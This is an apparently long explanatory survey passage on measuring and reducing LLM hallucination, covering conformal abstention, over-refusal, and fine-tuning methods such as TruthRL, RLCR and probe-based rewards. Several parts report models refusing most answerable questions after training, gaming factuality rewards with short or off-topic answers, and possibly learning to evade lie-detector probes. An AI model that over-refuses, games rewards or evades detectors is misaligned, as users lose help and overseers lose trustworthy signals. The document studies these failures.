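The guaranteed error rate is also an average over possible calibration sets, so the rate for any one set can be above or below it. With 99 calibration examples and a 10% limit, conformal factuality's true failure rate for a particular threshold is typically within about 3 percentage points of the target. Mohri and Hashimoto used only 25 answers in each calibration set, and the share of fully correct answers varied between sets with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. Abbasi-Yadkori and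 colleagues also tested stricter methods that limit the error rate with 95% confidence, but some of these withheld nearly every answer when there were few calibration examples.

The guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the labels. Mohri and Hashimoto graded claims by hand, using Google, and accepted subjective statements as correct. On the Temporal Sequences dataset, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues had the model compare its own answers with the reference, which they calculate could understate the error rate by up to 5 percentage points. The measured rate was 3.5%, so the true rate could be as high as 8.5%, above the 5% limit.

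### How the guarantee breaks

The argument about ranks fails if the new questions differ from the graded ones. The recalibrated threshold described above depends on the same assumption, and Moon measured how it performs on a new topic. After calibration on TriviaQA, the system answered 29% of the questions from PopQA, many of which are about obscure subjects, at t = 0.75. It scored worse than it would have by declining every question, which means that fewer than 75% of those answers were right. Calibration on PopQA reduced coverage on TriviaQA but did less harm.

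A change in users can have the same effect even if every topic was in the calibration set. Say a bot gives wrong answers to 4% of account questions and 24% of technical ones. If the share of technical questions rises from 30% to 50% after a product launch, the overall error rate rises from 10% to 14% with the same model and threshold.

A model update changes the scores themselves. If the new model repeats its answers more consistently but is no more accurate, its agreement scores rise, and more wrong answers pass the old threshold. The same can happen after a change to the prompt, the temperature or the search index. Even running one of Moon's models at 8-bit precision noticeably changed its score under the stated rule. A team should grade a new calibration sample after every such change.

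Adaptive methods adjust the threshold while the system runs. A simple version raises the threshold after each confirmed error and lowers it slightly after each confirmed correct answer. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) covers the harder case where the questions can change in the worst possible way and the system gets only partial feedback. Partial feedback is normal in products, because nobody finds out whether a withheld answer would have been right. These methods still need someone to notice the errors, but users often can't tell that a fluent answer is false.

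### Chance-constrained inference

Conformal methods limit an average over questions. Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, instead tests whether the model can meet a risk limit on one particular prompt. The software samples answers one at a time, and an automatic verifier marks each as valid or invalid. After n samples, the software computes the share of invalid answers and a margin of error,

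margin = √( ln(2 × log₂(2n) / δ) / (2n) )

where δ is the accepted chance of a wrong verdict, here 5%. There are three possible outcomes:

- If the share plus the margin is at or below the limit, the prompt passes, and the system shows the user the next answer it samples.
- If the share minus the margin is above the limit, the prompt fails, and the system declines.
- If neither has happened after 40 samples, the prompt is undecided, and the system also declines.

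This margin of error is wider than an ordinary one because the software checks the result after every sample, so it has many chances to stop when the result looks good only by luck.

Mohandas tried the method on Llama 3.3 70B with a limit of 40%, which is far too lenient for most products. All the easy questions passed, after 9.3 samples on average. Half the medium ones passed and half failed. All the hard ones, such as questions about future events, failed after 6.1 samples on average.

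Those sample counts don't fit the formula. Even if every sample is valid, the margin doesn't fall to 40% until the 17th sample, and a prompt whose samples are all invalid can't fail before the 7th. The experiment must have used a different margin from the one in the paper, so its results don't show how the published method would perform. Certifying a 5% limit for a single question would take more than 1,200 valid samples in a row under the published formula.

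The method also needs independent samples and, like the information-budget rule, a reliable verifier. A system with such a verifier can instead check only the answer it is about to show, which takes far fewer calls and gives more direct evidence. Mohandas acknowledges that automatic verifiers may be imperfect on open-ended questions. If the verifier accepts a misconception that the model repeats, the prompt will pass.

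### Questions wrongly refused

A system that declines every question makes no errors, so a test must also count the questions it wrongly refuses. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), instructions alone reduced hallucination to 0% for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on a mixed set of 50 items, but both models then refused 10% of the questions they could have answered.

Matched questions can measure both how often a system answers when it should decline and how often it declines when it should answer. An engineer can take a question and a passage that answers it, then make a copy with the crucial sentence deleted. The system should answer the first version and decline the second. Because the two versions are otherwise identical, the system can't score well just by declining questions that look difficult. Huang points out that both error rates should be reported with the system's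 coverage.

Closed-book questions need a different test, since whether a model can answer them depends on what it has learned. One approach is to make the model answer every question once, grade the answers, and count how many right ones the abstention rule would have withheld. When Moon combined the "I abstain" line with a threshold of 0.5, the final version of OLMo 3 7B declined 483 of 500 questions. It got 32% of those right when it had to answer, so the prompt withheld about 155 right answers. Some of that loss was justified, because an answer with a 30% chance of being right shouldn't pass a 50% threshold, but the loss on questions the model usually got right was avoidable.

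A refusal can also be too broad. If a question asks for the place and date of an event and the document gives only the place, the best reply states the place and says that the date is missing. Unlike a refusal rate for whole answers, scoring each part of the question separately gives credit for this partial answer.

### A worked example with 1,000 questions

The figures here are an illustration, not results from a test. Suppose an assistant runs on an open model and gets 800 of 1,000 questions right from memory. It then works through these steps:

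1. A probe scores each answer. It flags 140 of the 200 wrong answers and 160 of the 800 right ones, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.83.
2. The software searches for documents on the 300 flagged questions, and the model answers them again. Now 255 of the 300 answers are right.
3. A judge model compares these 300 drafts with their documents. It rejects 25 of the 45 wrong ones and 30 of the 255 right ones.
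4. The system declines the 55 questions whose drafts the judge rejected.

| After this step | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Selective risk | Extra calls in this step | Points, with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer from memory | 800 | 200 | 100% | 20% | None | 200 |
| Score | 800 | 200 | 100% | 20% | None | 200 |
| Retrieve for flagged questions | 895 | 105 | 100% | 10.5% | 300 searches, 300 model calls | 580 |
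| Check the new drafts | 895 | 105 | 100% | 10.5% | 300 judge calls | 580 |
| Decline rejected drafts | 865 | 80 | 94.5% | 8.5% | None | 625 |

If the system had declined the 300 flagged questions, its selective risk would have been almost the same, at 8.6%, but its coverage would have been only 70%, with 640 right answers instead of 865. Retrieval and checking add 225 right answers, using 300 searches and 600 calls. On a hosted model that doesn't expose its hidden states, the score might have to come from ten sampled answers per question, which would add 10,000 calls.

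The last step's value depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Of the 55 rejected drafts, 30 (55%) were right, which is below the break-even point of 75%, so withholding them gains 45 points. If the penalty were only 1 point, withholding them would lose 5. With a penalty of 19 points, the whole system would score −655, and the team would have to withhold many more answers or switch the assistant off.

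The threshold for the last step must be calibrated on drafts that reach that step. The 300 drafts that reach the judge are answers to the harder questions, so a threshold calibrated on all 1,000 would not have the same guarantee. The simplest solution is to run the whole system on a fresh set of graded questions and calibrate on its final answers.

Most of the remaining errors, 60 of 80, come from answers that the probe did not flag and that therefore never reach the judge. Suppose the team adds a second detector that normally catches 70% of wrong answers. If its mistakes were unrelated to the probe's, it would catch 42 of the 60 and leave 18. But the answers that got past the probe may be mostly misconceptions that the model has learned firmly, in which case a detector based on agreement between samples might catch only 10 and leave 50. Multiplying the miss rates of stages that tend to miss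 the same errors overstates their combined protection, so the team should run all the stages on the same graded answers and count the errors that every stage misses.

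## Does fine-tuning make a model hallucinate less?

Unlike prompts, detectors and thresholds, fine-tuning can change whether the model itself says "I don't know" when it hasn't learned the answer. Training small models to do this has cut wrong answers by more than half, mainly by replacing them with refusals rather than right answers. But a model fine-tuned on facts that are new to it tends to make more mistakes about facts it learned earlier.

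### Training on refusals

*R-Tuning* (2023) introduced the simplest method. As *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) describes it, software finds the training questions the model gets wrong, replaces their answers with a refusal such as "I don't know", and fine-tunes the model on these questions together with the ones it gets right.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on data in which half the facts were new to the model. When they trained it on the real answers, the model answered every test question and got 43.0% right. When they replaced the answers that were new to it with "I don't know", the model answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right. Per 100 questions, wrong answers fell from 57 to 22 and right answers fell from 43 to 36.

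Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, had less success with the same idea. They sampled 256 answers to each training question and changed the label to "I don't know" only if all 256 were wrong. Qwen2.5-7B then declined about 79% of questions on average over four test sets, and its correct answers fell from 22.7% to 9.8%. A model that had solved 83% of a set of school mathematics problems declined 91% of them after this training.

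*Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) attributes over-refusal partly to conflicting labels. Two questions can have very similar hidden states, but the training data labels one with its answer and the other with "I don't know". The model may then learn to decline both.

### Training on pairs of answers

Preference training uses two answers to the same prompt, one more accurate than the other. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023) did this with direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimizes

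loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(p(c)/p₀(c)) − ln(p(r)/p₀(r))])

Here c is the chosen answer and r is the rejected one. p is a probability under the model being trained, and p₀ is the same probability under the original model. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from the original. The loss falls as the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

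To build the pairs, *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) sampled ten answers to each prompt and used software to check every claim against web pages. It kept the two answers with the largest gap in the share of supported claims, provided their lengths differed by no more than 10%. Without that limit, the more accurate answer is usually the shorter one, and the model learns to write less.

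The chosen answer in a preference pair may still contain false sentences, so *Mask-DPO* (2025) trains only on its true sentences and on the false sentences of the rejected answer. DPO also works with unfaithful statements. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) applies it to pairs of summaries.

In tests by Wei and colleagues, DPO helped only a little. When Llama 3.1 8B answered with retrieved documents, its share of wrong answers fell from 54.1% to 51.1%. Repeating the training with new preference pairs built from the updated model lowered it to 31.7% after three rounds, but a fourth round raised it to 42.8%.

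### A reward for declining

In reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers throughout training and a verifier scores them, so the examples don't go out of date. Whether the model learns to guess depends on the scores. Many developers reward only right answers, while TruthRL, the method of Wei and colleagues, also distinguishes refusals from errors:

| Reward | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong | Expected reward for answering at 30% confidence | At 70% |
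|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or not | +1 | −1 | −1 | −0.4 | +0.4 |
| TruthRL | +1 | 0 | −1 | −0.4 | +0.4 |

At 30% confidence, answering has an expected reward of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. This is higher than the −1 for declining under the right-or-not reward, so the model should guess. Under TruthRL, declining scores 0, so the model should decline at 30% confidence and answer at 70%. TruthRL's break-even point is 50%, and a developer can move it to another threshold t by setting the reward for declining to 2t − 1, as in an earlier method that *TIAR* (2026) describes.

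The training algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each question and makes those with rewards above the group's average more likely. With TruthRL's rewards, "I don't know" scores above average exactly when the group has more wrong answers than right ones. With the right-or-not reward, it never scores above average, and refusals soon disappear.

This may help explain why models trained to reason often hallucinate more. Chen and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1's hallucination rate was 10 percentage points higher than that of DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason at length before answering. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites a finding that fine-tuning for reasoning made abstention 24% worse.

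### TruthRL with and without retrieval

Wei and colleagues trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions with web pages, and tested on CRAG and three other sets. The averages for Llama 3.1 8B were:

| Documents | Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| None | On the reference answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| None | On refusals | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
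| None | Right-or-not reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| None | TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Retrieved | None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Retrieved | Right-or-not reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Retrieved | TruthRL | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

When the model answered without documents, TruthRL removed three in five wrong answers and lowered the share of right answers by only about 1 percentage point. But about 40% of the answers the model still gave were wrong, and about 30% were wrong when it had documents.

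Retrieval alone gave Llama more right answers but no fewer wrong ones. It helped Qwen2.5-7B more, cutting wrong answers from 61.4% to 46.5% and raising right ones from 22.7% to 38.6%. TruthRL training alone cut Qwen's wrong answers to 12.9%, but its right answers also fell, to 18.6%. Combining the two gave Qwen 14.6% wrong answers and 37.6% right ones. In these tests, training mostly removed wrong answers, while retrieval mostly added right ones. Retrieval does much better when the documents contain the answers, as in the GPT-5.4 test described earlier.

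The gain was also smaller for a larger model. Llama 3.3 70B's rate of wrong answers fell from 28.6% to 21.0%, while its rate of right answers stayed at about 51%.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for declining and tested the results on CRAG:

| Reward for declining | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right minus wrong | Right minus 3 × wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 | −23.0 |
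| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| +0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 | 3.1 |

They recommend a reward of 0 because it has the best "right minus wrong" score, which gives an error the same weight as a right answer. If an error counts three times as much, +0.5 is the best of the three rewards. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also found that the size of this reward directly controls the trade-off between accuracy and errors.

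A bad verifier can ruin the training. When Wei and colleagues replaced the judge model with fixed rules, the trained model declined about 96% of the questions and got none right. Perhaps the rules rejected correct answers that were worded differently from the reference answers, which would have left declining as the only safe choice.

According to *KARL* (2026), models trained with rewards for abstaining still abstain too often and lose accuracy. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) tries to prevent this in search agents by adjusting the reward to each question. The base reward for abstaining is 1 − p, where p is the model's estimated chance of answering correctly. If the model abstains more often in a batch than those estimates predict, the method lowers the reward, to as little as −1.

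### Training for calibrated confidence

A model can also learn to state how likely its answer is to be right, and leave the decision to withhold it to other software. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version RLCR. Its reward is

c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. If an answer has a 30% chance of being right, stating 30% gives an expected reward of 0.3 − 0.21 = 0.09, while stating 95% gives −0.33. In general, a model that states its true chance p earns p² on average, so it also gains by finding better answers.

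A logarithmic penalty lacks this property, because the same answer would earn −0.31 at best, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% would earn 0.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions and removed some of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of them. The table compares RLCR with a right-or-not reward. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy:

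| Test | Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Right-or-not reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | The same, plus a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Six other sets | Right-or-not reward | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Six other sets | The same, plus a separate classifier | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Six other sets | RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

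RLCR didn't reduce wrong answers on HotpotQA, where the model answered every question and got 38% wrong. Its confidence scores help when software uses them to withhold the low-confidence answers. On HotpotQA, a separate classifier did nearly as well as RLCR, and the average probability of the answer's tokens was slightly better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.72. RLCR had a clearer lead on unfamiliar questions, but its confidence there was still off by 21 points on average.

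Writing out the reasons for doubt raised the average response length from 92 tokens to 249. When Damani and colleagues told the trained model to skip these reasons, it used 113 tokens and had a calibration error of 0.09 on HotpotQA.

### Short, vague and off-topic answers

In long answers, a model can avoid errors by writing less. Chen and colleagues found that rewarding only the share of true claims led to shorter, less detailed answers. Rewarding detail as well leaves another loophole. In an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes was said he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Their final reward is

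F/(T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × W

where F is the number of supported claims and T the number of all claims. W is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to the original model's answer, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set the importance of detail and relevance. On six test sets, the hallucination rate fell by 23.1 percentage points on average, while the answers contained 23% more supported facts.

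*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) gives an answer a reward of 1 if a verifier finds no contradiction with retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it gets the same reward as a correct answer. Training also penalizes the model for drifting from the original model's probabilities, which keeps it from declining every question.

Training Qwen3-8B with an all-or-nothing reward cut the share of false claims in its long answers from 76.2% to 45.8%. DPO cut it to 66.9%, and a reward based on the share of supported claims cut it to 51.7%. The all-or-nothing reward lowered the score on a test of general helpfulness by 1.4%, while the share-based reward lowered it by 22.8%. On short questions, the all-or-nothing reward cut wrong answers from 60.6% to 27.6%.

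The exact size of these gains is uncertain because the paper's figures are inconsistent. It gives a second starting rate for long answers, 61.9%. Its abstract reports 44% and 22% fewer wrong answers on the two short-answer sets, which can't combine into the 54% drop implied by the figures above.

### Probes as the reward

Checking every claim with a search is expensive, so Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes on hidden states to score the answers of Gemma 3 12B. The method has three steps:

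1. One probe finds the factual claims in an answer, and another flags those that are probably false.
2. In a separate prompt, the model chooses whether to keep, retract or correct each flagged claim.
3. A third or fourth probe scores the retraction or correction, and this score becomes part of the reward.

Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search labeled the training data for the probes. Computing the rewards for 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 using Gemini directly.

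Prasad and colleagues report 58% fewer hallucinations, but only 10 of those 58 percentage points come from the trained model writing fewer false claims. Another 35 come from inserting corrections while the model is still writing, which makes the rest of the answer more accurate, and 13 come from the corrections themselves. The full system also generates 32 versions of each correction and keeps the best. Without the training, the same probes and inserted corrections reduced hallucinations by roughly 31%.

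The closest thing to an abstention rate is the share of false claims the system retracts, because it doesn't decline whole questions. Of every 100 hallucinations in the test, the probes caught 56. The model corrected about 12 of these, retracted 20 and handled 24 badly. Its answers didn't become vaguer, since they contained an average of 63.4 factual claims after training and 63.6 before.

Training against a detector can also teach a model to evade it. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) found that whether this happens depends on the detector's accuracy and the training method. To reduce this risk, Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model. The model in training therefore couldn't raise its reward by changing its own hidden states, though it could still learn to write text that fools the probes.

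Gemini's labels suggest that training didn't lead to evasion, since real corrections became more common as it progressed. But the probes were trained on the same kind of Gemini labels, so this check could miss errors that Gemini and the probes share. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that longer training might still lead to evasion.

### Facts that are new to the model

Teams often fine-tune a model to teach it facts, such as details of their products. Gekhman and colleagues showed that this can damage what it has already learned. They counted a fact as new if PaLM 2-S never gave the right answer in 170 attempts, then trained the model only on such facts. At the best stopping point, it still correctly answered 95.6% of the questions it had reliably answered before training. Once it had learned all the new facts, this fell to 55.8%.

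The model learned new facts more slowly than it adapted to familiar ones, so stopping early prevented most of the damage. Removing the new facts from the training data or relabelling them "I don't know" also helped. All these results come from one model.

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. After the models trained on 8,000 familiar facts and 8,000 new ones, their accuracy on other familiar facts fell by about 15 points from its peak. Accuracy stayed stable without the new facts.

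One explanation is that the model learns a habit of answering even when it hasn't learned the fact. Kaplan and colleagues tested this by teaching Qwen the countries of invented places. Some had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". After a million facts, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points with the realistic names but by no more than 4 with the codes. A habit of guessing should have reduced accuracy by a similar amount in both cases, so the better explanation is that new facts interfere with old ones about similar names. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports a related effect in which newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts.

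The proposed remedy is self-distillation. This method trains the model briefly on familiar facts, freezes a copy, then continues training on all the data while penalizing the model for deviating from the copy's token probabilities. This reduced the loss on old facts from 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned almost as many new facts. Training only the attention layers also protected the old facts, but the model learned just 1% of the new ones. LoRA adapters gave little protection.

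Standard training on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, an ordinary instruction-following dataset, lowered accuracy on familiar facts by 7.4 points from its peak. Self-distillation limited the drop to 1.7 points and attention-only training to 0.9.

### Data, computation and access

Refusal and preference training require the model's weights or a provider's fine-tuning service. Probe-based rewards also require hidden states.

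Producing the labels can take more computation than the training, because software has to test what each model already knows. Gekhman and colleagues ran PaLM 2-S more than 15 million times to sort their questions. TruthRL's standard version avoids this step, but it needs reference answers and a reliable judge model. Wei and colleagues used eight H100 data-centre processors to train 8-billion-parameter models with it. Checking long answers during training is even slower. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had to cut the checking time per answer from two minutes to under five seconds before they could use their reward.

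A team that replaces its model has to repeat the fine-tuning but can keep its search index. For facts that change often, retrieval also avoids the interference that Kaplan and colleagues measured. Fine-tuning is more useful for teaching the model to decline questions that the documents don't answer.
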